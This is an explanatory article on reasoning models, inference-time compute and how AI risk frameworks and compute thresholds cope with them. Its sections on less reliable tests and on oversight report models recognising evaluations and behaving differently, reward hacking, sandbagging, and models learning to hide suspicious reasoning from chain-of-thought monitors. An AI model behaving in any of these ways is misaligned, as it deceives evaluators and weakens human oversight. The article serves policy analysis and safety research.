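# Reasoning models and AI risk frameworks

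## What reasoning models are and what risk frameworks assumed before them

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write intermediate steps before its final answer. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Such models usually do better with more computing power for these steps, so the same trained model can perform weakly or strongly depending on how much it uses. Risk frameworks are the laws, codes of practice and company policies that define when an AI model counts as dangerous and what must then happen. Much of their design dates from 2023 and 2024, when a model's abilities seemed largely fixed once its training ended.

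### From tokens to written steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one of the likely tokens, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Each round takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Engineers count these operations in FLOP.

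Each round takes about the same amount of computation, however hard the question is. A model that answers at once therefore does very little computation before the first word of its answer. Intermediate steps add rounds and put partial results into the text, where later rounds can use them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference with two responses, adapted from real outputs, to a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it meets the grinder and stays dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" first and then explained the answer, accounting for sugar being white by putting the cube into dark coffee. A reasoning model went through the clues one at a time, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean because of the clue about the morning. Just before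 the end of its chain of thought, the text between the question and the final answer, it said that the pencil and the candle fit well, for a reason that makes little sense, but it still chose the coffee bean. Whether such text reliably records how the model reached its answer is a separate question.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers build a model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training then adjusts the model, in part through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward and less likely when they do not. For chatbots, the reward long came from a second model trained to imitate people's judgments when comparing answers. In mathematics or programming, a program can instead compare the answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement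 Learning* (2026) gives these automatic checks as one reason why reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning systems of 2024 to 2026.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in unusual detail. For an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a pre-trained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating human examples. The instructions asked only for a reasoning process followed by an answer, each between its own markers. For every question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to the format, and the training algorithm then compared the attempts with one another:

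advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Ignoring format, a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable, and it limits how much a single update can change the model. The model improves on questions that it gets right only some of the time, because if all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, their rewards don't differ and there is nothing to learn from.

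The reward did not depend on what the steps said, but during training they grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens and began to include checks of earlier work and changes of approach. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Part of the gain came late in the run, when DeepSeek-AI raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped.

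R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. It also used trained models, rather than a fixed rule, to reward helpfulness and harmlessness.

This kind of training consists largely of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the chains of thought a model writes at inference become material for its further training. The line between training compute and inference-time compute (the computation used to run a model) is therefore less sharp than the names suggest.

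### Three ways to spend compute on an answer

After training, the most direct way to use more compute is to let the chain of thought run longer. OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), includes a chart in which accuracy on the AIME rises steadily as the compute for each answer grows. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published benchmark scores with the number of tokens used to achieve them and found that performance levels off past a certain point, though newer models can generally use more tokens before that happens.

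Another way to use compute is to have the model answer the same question many times independently and then select one answer, most simply by majority vote. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Voting helps much less when a model is rarely right. In the appendix to the same announcement, GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model without this training, improves only from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 attempts.

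How a model's attempts are selected can matter as much as the attempts themselves. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field, when tests and a scoring function chose its submissions. Choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the same trained model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

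Agents spend compute in another way, by calling a model repeatedly. The model is connected to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. It produces an action, software carries the action out, and the result goes into the model's input for the next call. *The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, says that a single task can take up to hundreds of calls, each with its own extended reasoning, and that together these calls can use far more compute than training the model did. The compute claim is plausible only for all the tasks that a model's users give it combined, and is hard to believe for a single task. A task with 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 250,000 times less than a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

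Researchers do not all divide the field in this way. *SPIRAL* (2026) counts tool calls as part of a single line of reasoning and treats merging several attempts as a separate operation. The methods can also be combined, as when an agent takes a vote before each action, but they are not interchangeable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 model on tasks with many dependent steps. The model either wrote a chain of thought at each turn or answered several times without one and took a majority vote, using the same average number of tokens. Voting improved performance only slightly, far less than the chain of thought did, although earlier work had found voting highly competitive in mathematics. An inference budget, the limit on tokens, attempts, time or money for one task, is therefore a poor guide to performance unless one also knows how the model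 uses it.

Extra inference compute helps some tasks more than others. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with objectively checkable solutions and on tasks that take people a long time. A user can use a thousand times the normal amount of compute on a deep mathematical problem and no extra on a letter. Additional pre-training doesn't allow this choice, because a larger model costs more to run on every question.

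Reasoning models spread quickly. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared the same month. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes reasoning models at that time as "a recent development with uncertain implications". By 2026, the leading models were all reasoning models, and the report's second edition attributes much of the past year's progress to post-training and to compute used when models run.

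### The four steps of a risk framework

Most risk frameworks start with a trigger that identifies which models need attention. A capability test then checks whether such a model can do specified dangerous things, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. If it can, or if the developer cannot rule it out, the framework requires safeguards, such as output filters, protection of the parameters against theft, or a halt to release. Monitoring continues after that to catch misuse and failures that the test missed.

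In the European Union, the sequence begins with training compute. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 51* of the AI Act, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and hence poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 covers the remaining steps, describing how developers of the most advanced models can meet their obligations on evaluations, risk mitigation, information security and reporting of serious incidents.

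Company policies tend to start from a model's capabilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, as of late 2025 the policy of the AI company Magic set thresholds on capability benchmarks, and a model that crossed them had to undergo dangerous-capability evaluations and receive further protection. OpenAI's policy had two levels. A model that reached "High" in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needed security controls and safeguards, while "Critical" meant halting further development until stricter ones existed. Such rules are usually called if-then commitments. They can take effect even when a developer is unsure whether a new model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule it out.

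Risk frameworks differ in how binding they are. Laws such as the AI Act and California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements, bind the companies within their scope. The European code is voluntary but helps companies comply with the AI Act, and more than two dozen had signed it by December 2025. Company policies are promises that the companies can rewrite. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues note that no standardised external audits exist to check whether companies follow them. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on the *International AI Safety Report*. Officials and companies draw on its findings, but it imposes no obligations and makes no specific policy recommendations.

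### Three assumptions

This design assumes that training compute indicates capability, that a test before release measures what a model can do, and that risk begins at release. These assumptions were reasonable for the language models of 2023. A model used about the same amount of compute per token for every customer, so the quality of its answers depended mostly on its training, and testers saw roughly what later users would see.

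The link between training compute and capability comes from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. Training compute is useful to legislators because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and because it separates a handful of systems from the thousands that need no attention. The essay from Forethought describes this approach as regulating dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of objects. European officials never took the link to be exact. In the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, part of the preamble that explains the Act, training compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The Commission's AI Office went further in a working document, calling it "an imperfect proxy", according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. The current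 debate is about how imperfect the proxy has become, and the usual test case is DeepSeek-R1, which rivalled o1 with less training compute than the European threshold.

A pre-release test runs a model at a particular inference budget, and Caparelli Piochi argues that the result cannot describe the same model when someone later runs it with a larger budget. The difficulty appeared with the first reasoning model, o1. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, "could not confidently upper-bound the capabilities" of the o1 models in the time it had access to them, according to a statement quoted in the forum post *OpenAI o1*. Recital 111 also states that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it reaches the market. This is odd in a system that relies so heavily on what developers learn before release, but it leaves room for later correction.

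The scope of the AI Act most clearly reflects the idea that risk begins at release. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Company policies do not all share this assumption. OpenAI's rule halting development at the "Critical" level, for example, implies that a model can be dangerous before any customer has it. Reasoning models are a further reason to examine how companies use models internally, because a developer can run them at great expense on its own premises, including to produce training data for their successors. Bengio and colleagues observe that outsiders know particularly little about the systems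 that companies use only internally.

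## The risks that policy documents attribute to reasoning models

Reasoning models were a late addition to the official literature on AI risk. The 96 experts behind the first *International AI Safety Report* finished writing on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced test results for o3, a newer reasoning model than o1, and the report's chair, Bengio (2025), added a note about them before publication in January. On some tests of programming and science, o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts. Bengio argued that because earlier gains in these fields had brought more evidence of risks such as cyber and biological attacks, the new gains could have "profound implications for AI risks". He also mentioned energy use, effects on jobs, and loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Nobody yet had evidence of o3's effects outside tests, and he had no information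 that would confirm or rule out a major new risk.

Four more documents followed within thirteen months. The First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in October 2025 and covered capabilities and risks. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and came out in November. In December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of its tests on more than 30 systems. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) followed in February. The risks that these documents connect with reasoning fall into four groups: stronger help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks; less reliable tests; weaker or uncertain oversight; and wider access through open and distilled models.

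| Document | Date | Risks connected with reasoning | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, chair's note | January 2025 | Cyber and biological attacks, loss of control | o3's benchmark scores; none from real use |
| Bengio and colleagues, First Key Update | October 2025 | Help with weapons and hacking; harder oversight of systems that work longer with less supervision; models that behave differently under test | Benchmarks, developers' precautionary safeguards, a small number of laboratory studies |
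| Bengio and colleagues, Second Key Update | November 2025 | Models that learn to hide suspicious reasoning steps | Training experiments |
| UK AI Security Institute | December 2025 | Longer tasks without human guidance; deliberate underperformance that is harder to detect if models write fewer steps | The institute's own tests; the point about fewer steps is a conjecture |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 edition | February 2026 | Abilities that grow after development; recognition of tests; spread through distillation | One model's scores at several compute levels, extracts from o3's chains of thought, reported distillation costs |

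Agreement among these five documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. Four belong to one series, and the UK AI Security Institute, which wrote the fifth, also provides part of that series' secretariat, although the series' writing team has full discretion over the content. The documents also share much of their evidence. The First Key Update and the 2026 edition both rely on the same comparison of AI models with virologists, the same hacking competition and the same release decisions by three AI developers.

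China, India, Brazil and Kenya are among the countries that nominated advisers to the series. The Second Key Update lists three sets of rules from outside Europe and North America: China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a guide on generative AI from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and South Korea's Basic Act on AI. It describes them in terms of transparency, labelling, evaluation before release and incident reporting. It mentions no provision on reasoning models in any of them, though their own texts may contain one.

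### Separating reasoning from everything else

To test whether a risk comes from reasoning, a researcher would take one trained model, keep its tools and instructions fixed, and vary only the reasoning. Two examples in the 2026 edition come close to this test, though neither involves a dangerous task. Some models improved abruptly at adding large numbers once researchers told them to work step by step. A model called s1 scored substantially higher in competition mathematics and on doctoral-level science questions as researchers allowed it more inference-time compute. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence on reasoning techniques comes from mathematics and programming, and that researchers still have to establish how far the gains carry over to other fields.

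Switching reasoning off would measure only part of its effect, because reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters and those changes remain when the model answers without a chain of thought. Measuring the effect of the training as well requires comparing the model with its version from before that training. DeepSeek's record of R1-Zero's improvement during training provides such a comparison, but again only in mathematics.

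In other cases, reasoning improved at the same time as training compute and scaffolding. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues report that the four largest models to date, measured by training compute, all appeared in 2025, alongside the advances in reasoning. The caption on Bengio's chart of o3's scores credits some recent gains partly to better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a way to divide up a task.

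The UK AI Security Institute considers it likely that reasoning and scaffolding reinforce each other. This is plausible, since a model must keep track of what it is looking for to make good use of a web browser, and it needs tools to act on its plans. If the two do depend on each other, removing either one could undo most of the gain, so no fixed share of it can be attributed to reasoning. The institute's charts also cannot show how much reasoning contributed, because they plot the best score so far and do not name the models.

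High scores may also overstate what reasoning contributes outside exams. The First Key Update cites one study in which reasoning models failed on problems above a certain complexity even with ample compute, and another in which performance fell by up to 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. Critics take such results as signs of sophisticated pattern-matching. For risk assessment, that dispute matters less than the fact that attackers' tasks rarely resemble exam questions, which makes higher exam scores weak evidence of better performance in attacks.

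### Cyberattacks

Both the First Key Update and the 2026 edition report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI models to analyse known software vulnerabilities and write code for hacking tools. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people involved only in critical decisions.

Much of the documented skill at finding software vulnerabilities has sources besides reasoning. Bengio and colleagues attribute models' ability to find flaws in public code to the large amount of relevant training data. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, but the competitors' AI systems could also use conventional security tools, so the score reflects both AI and those tools.

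The UK AI Security Institute ran the experiment that best separates these factors, although it varied the scaffolding (the instructions and tools around the model) and not the reasoning. Its staff spent two weeks improving one model's scaffolding. The model then reached a 25% success rate on a set of hacking tasks with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before, so good scaffolding can evidently replace much of the inference-time compute.

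Reasoning could still plausibly help agents carry out long attacks. The agents of 2025 often failed because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an attack or could not recover from simple errors. Better intermediate steps should help with all three problems, though this is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The most visible response to this risk came from developers. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3, which adds stronger protection against theft of the model and restrictions aimed at misuse for weapons. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model crossed the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. OpenAI activated its "High"-level safeguards for the first time, for ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning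 version of GPT-5, also without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because the model's technical knowledge of such weapons had reached an early-warning level.

These decisions concern whole systems. Deep Think and the reasoning version of GPT-5 spend extra compute on intermediate steps, while ChatGPT Agent also operates tools. Google DeepMind cited its model's knowledge as the reason for its decision, and models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training. The decisions are good evidence that developers were unsure about their strongest models, but little evidence of whether reasoning, tool use or pre-training made the difference.

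AI models first outperformed people with doctorates on the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended biology questions at the beginning of 2024, and they overtook experts at diagnosing failed laboratory experiments in the middle of that year. Reasoning models cannot have created either lead, because OpenAI did not release o1 until September 2024, but they may have extended both. By late 2025, the best systems scored almost 90% higher than the experts on the diagnostic questions.

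The case that reasoning contributes to the risk is stronger for laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Writing one requires planning a long procedure in which a single missing component can ruin the result. The institute scores protocols from 1 to 10 and treats anything below 5 as unworkable. Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024, just as reasoning models were appearing. The timing is consistent with reasoning having helped, but without the names of the models it does not show that reasoning was responsible.

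Designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, might now take days with AI instead of weeks. The institute itself attributes this mainly to agentic capabilities: finding DNA sequences in several databases, combining knowledge and running specialised software. Models could find the sequences but still had trouble with the whole design, for example joining the sequences in the wrong order.

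In the test that gets the most attention in the 2026 edition, o3 outperformed 94% of the experts on questions about problems in virology laboratories. This result is also limited, because it compares a reasoning model with people and doesn't show how the same model would have done if it had answered immediately.

Making a weapon takes more than knowing the answers to such questions. Uplift studies try to come closer to testing whether AI helps people make one, by giving one group an AI model and another only the internet. For legal and safety reasons, researchers usually set harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The institute asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Those with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by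 the chance of failure, so this is not 4.7 times the success rate. For instance, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with models would have.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models without safeguards substantially helped people with tasks used as proxies for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, mostly without statistical significance, but they used small samples and models that were soon out of date.

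In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, which is four people and five people respectively if the groups were about equal in size. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better. The trial therefore found no evidence that the models helped novices finish the sequence. It makes a very large effect unlikely, but AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

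This result is compatible with the institute's finding on protocols, because novices can fail at the bench even with good instructions. However, the institute also reports from internal studies that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. That link may arise because persistent people both consult the model more and succeed more often. So far, there is better evidence that models help with planning than that they help with execution.

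The trial's results do not make the safeguards of 2025 look excessive. Developers had to decide before these results existed, using tests that could not rule out serious help from the models, and their policies call for protection in that situation. The trial also used models from mid-2025 and tested novices, whereas experts disagree about whether AI would mainly help beginners or make people with existing skills more efficient. The results do weaken the case for citing the safeguards as evidence that the models help people build weapons. The trial also cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because it compared people with and without AI models.

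The safeguards offer partial protection. The UK AI Security Institute found a general method of bypassing them in every system it tested. For biological misuse, though, the expert work needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

### Less reliable tests

The link to reasoning is much more direct here, because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, more inference-time compute alone can raise a model's abilities after development. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it does not maximise this compute in its tests, and so may underestimate what models can do, particularly when an attacker is using them.

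The documents also warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Some of the evidence comes from o3, which wrote in its chain of thought during two evaluations that the task might be a test. It is less clear what reasoning contributes. Working through the details of a strange task may well help a model identify it as artificial. But a model that answers at once might react to the same clues without leaving a written trace. Researchers would then find more cases among reasoning models partly because these models write out their reasoning.

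Reward hacking has a clearer connection to how developers train reasoning models. It occurs when a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks strengthens any behavior that passes the check, including tricks the programmer didn't foresee. The 2026 edition reports early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find such tricks. If a model exploits a loophole in a safety test, its score may not measure what the evaluators intended.

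### A window for overseers

The same documents also say that written reasoning can help with oversight. In the First Key Update, Bengio and colleagues suggest that intermediate steps could reveal worrying behaviour before it does harm. The Second Key Update lists chain-of-thought monitors, which review these steps, among the methods available to developers, along with filters on user requests and model answers.

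The UK AI Security Institute ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms so that it appears less capable. The Institute found no case in which a model wrote that it intended to sandbag, but this method can't detect intentions that a model doesn't put into writing. A few models did notice that they were being tested and acted differently.

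That dependence is a concern because stated steps do not always match how the model reached its answer, according to studies cited in the First Key Update. Bengio and colleagues add in the Second Key Update that training can make this worse. If developers give a model feedback on the content of its chain of thought, it may learn to leave out the suspicious steps and still produce the unwanted result. The institute is concerned that more capable models might handle harder tasks with fewer written steps, which would leave monitors less to read even if the models had not learned to hide anything.

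These risks are specific to reasoning models because they largely involve losing an advantage that earlier models never offered. A model that answers at once produces no intermediate text to inspect. An unreliable chain of thought is worse for overseers than having no such text only if they trust it, for example by dropping other checks because the text looks harmless.

The First Key Update also claims, more broadly, that step-by-step problem-solving, longer operation and better use of tools together create new difficulties for oversight. This claim depends mostly on autonomy. An agent can send a message or alter a file before anyone reviews its work, and some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts. A reasoning model that only writes an answer for a person to read doesn't raise this problem, however long it takes.

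### Wider access

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Chains of thought work well for this because they show the student model a method as well as a result. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000, excluding pre-training, to fine-tune its V3 model on reasoning outputs from R1. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs an existing teacher model, but it can spread abilities quickly, even from models whose parameters are secret.

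The spread also depends on how far freely available models lag behind the leading ones. At the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. The four-month figure comes from an index of common benchmarks. The eight-month figure, which the institute regards as an upper limit, comes from the length of tasks that models can complete. The institute suggests that the two figures may differ because developers behind the frontier tune their models more heavily for popular benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. For misuse that requires many steps, the eight-month figure is probably the better guide.

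According to the institute, the gap had already been narrowing for a year and a half when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so reasoning did not start this trend. The basic difficulty with open-weight models is also older than reasoning models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer cannot recall the model. Bengio and colleagues note in the Second Key Update that even attempts to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge can fail, because further training on fewer than 100 examples may restore that knowledge.

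Some of the most worrying open tools in biology are specialised models trained on biological data, for example to design proteins, rather than reasoning models. The 2026 edition cites a study that found high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing tools, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. General-purpose agents are relevant because they can operate such tools for people who lack the expertise.

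Open release of a reasoning model also gives users control over its inference budget. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit how long it works on a request and monitor what it writes. Someone who has downloaded the model decides whether to monitor it and how long it works, limited only by the hardware they can afford.

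## Does inference-time compute defeat training-compute thresholds?

Training compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do if whoever runs the model decides how long it works on a task, as Toby Ord argued in his February 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He pointed out that laws use training compute as a proxy for capability, but inference-time compute raises capability too. So a model trained below a legal threshold can, with enough inference, match one trained above it, and its developer takes on none of the extra duties.

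His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. With 10,000 times the usual inference-time compute, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The estimate roughly fits a rule of thumb from the same essay:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Multiplying inference by 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, adds 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders, which puts the model at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little short of Ord's figure. The studies behind the rule support anything from 0.5 to 1 in place of 0.7, so the same model could be anywhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP. With 0.7, about 27 times the usual inference is enough to pass the European threshold.

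Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, and LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* bases the case for thresholds on it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends such triggers but calls training compute a very crude proxy. Training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Ord is therefore attacking a link that defenders of thresholds already consider weak, and his argument depends on how much weaker inference-time compute makes it.

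In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a more cautious version of Ord's argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Ord now writes that inference complicates the strategy of compute thresholds, rather than "breaking" it. He adds that the most capable models will probably still be those with a lot of training compute, and that regulators need not abandon thresholds. He keeps the example of the 10²⁴ model.

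### How much training can inference replace?

The best-known estimate comes from *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI. It expresses the benefit of reasoning as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase a model's pre-training compute to reach the same score without reasoning. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's models, used it to estimate the training compute that o1's score would have required, and divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the gain was about nine. Across other pairs of models and two mathematics tests, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with about ten in the middle.

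Only part of this gain comes from inference. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7, assuming that 3.7 is 3.5 with added reasoning training, and found that reasoning training and extended thinking contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so a tenfold gain means roughly threefold from each. This split probably overstates training's share, because the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one even with extended thinking switched off.

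A tenfold gain would undermine the European threshold, because any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP could then perform like one above 10²⁵. But this gain is a hundred times smaller than the one in Ord's example, and it was measured on tests with checkable answers, where reasoning helps most. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

Ruiloba Portilla quotes the same tenfold figure in a detailed reply to Ord, which he wrote as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The reply is not MIRI's official view, but MIRI has an interest in the answer because its governance team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

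Ruiloba Portilla and Ord agree on the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. One order of inference therefore replaces about 0.71 orders of training, almost exactly Ord's 0.7. The token counts Ruiloba Portilla quotes suggest that somewhat less inference is needed. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million, which is 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more. The ratio in FLOP would probably be lower still, because a model with less training is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. These numbers are rough, because they compare averages of the ten best models in each class rather than one model at two compute budgets,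 and because most of the training figures for closed models are outside estimates.

Ruiloba Portilla and Ord disagree about how far extra inference compute can improve a model's performance. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off in every period he examined, and that models with more training compute do better at any given number of tokens. Ord concedes that current techniques often reach a plateau, which the GovAI version places after "a few orders of magnitude". His own example requires four orders of magnitude. He argues that developers keep finding ways to use more inference, and points to a chart on which OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But o3 and o1-mini are different models, so the chart doesn't show that one trained model can make good use of a ten-thousandfold increase. In the GovAI version's caption, Ord claims gains over only three orders of magnitude.

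Other measurements point to a ceiling that depends on the model. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 open models, each writing one chain of thought per problem. On easier mathematics tests, accuracy stopped rising at less than 10¹⁶ FLOP. On harder ones it kept rising for longer, but more inference did not enable a model to solve problems beyond its ability. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five sizes of model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with up to 70 billion parameters, on more than 4,000 problems each. Performance decayed exponentially, and the scale of this decay grew as a power of the number of parameters, so larger models could solve larger and harder problems.

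Repeated sampling may soften this ceiling, and Ruiloba Portilla says that his analysis leaves it out. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average needs 69 attempts for an even chance of solving it. One that succeeds once in 10,000 needs about 6,900. As long as the chance of success per attempt is above zero, a hard problem requires more compute but is still solvable. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) draws on results of this kind. On a mathematics benchmark, ten times as many samples improved performance as much as five times the training compute, which matches Ord's rate. On a coding benchmark, a thousandfold increase in inference compute was equivalent to more than a hundredfold increase in training compute.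 The paper estimates that five to six extra orders of magnitude of inference compute could save three to four orders of magnitude of training compute, which would be enough for Ord's example.

However, a lucky attempt is useful only to someone who can recognise it. An attacker can check hacking code by running it, but would have to try 7,000 protocols in a laboratory to find out which one is correct. The gain from repeated sampling is therefore probably much larger in cybersecurity than in biology.

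The benefit of extra inference compute also depends on task difficulty. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger trained with about nine times as much compute. Ruiloba Portilla reports that the larger model scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test of agents. If this pattern holds, a small model that reasons for a long time falls furthest behind on the hardest tasks, where serious dangers are also most likely. But this evidence comes from one pair of models at a few settings. Overall, a roughly tenfold gain from inference compute has reasonable support, and a hundredfold gain is plausible where a program can check the answers, but so far nobody has shown a thousandfold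 gain across a wide range of tasks.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a test case

Critics of training-compute thresholds usually cite DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model that fell below one. Caparelli Piochi uses the term "threshold decoupling gap" for the problem that developers can reach frontier capability without the additional scrutiny by combining training below the threshold with extended inference. On the accompanying poster, Caparelli Piochi puts R1's training at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, and notes that the model matched the performance OpenAI reported for o1.

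R1's matching o1 with less training compute is weaker evidence about inference than it looks, because o1 is a reasoning model too. Inference can explain this only if R1's chains of thought were much longer than o1's. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so even how much less R1 used is uncertain. Inference can, however, help explain why R1 beats models that answer immediately, including some trained with more compute.

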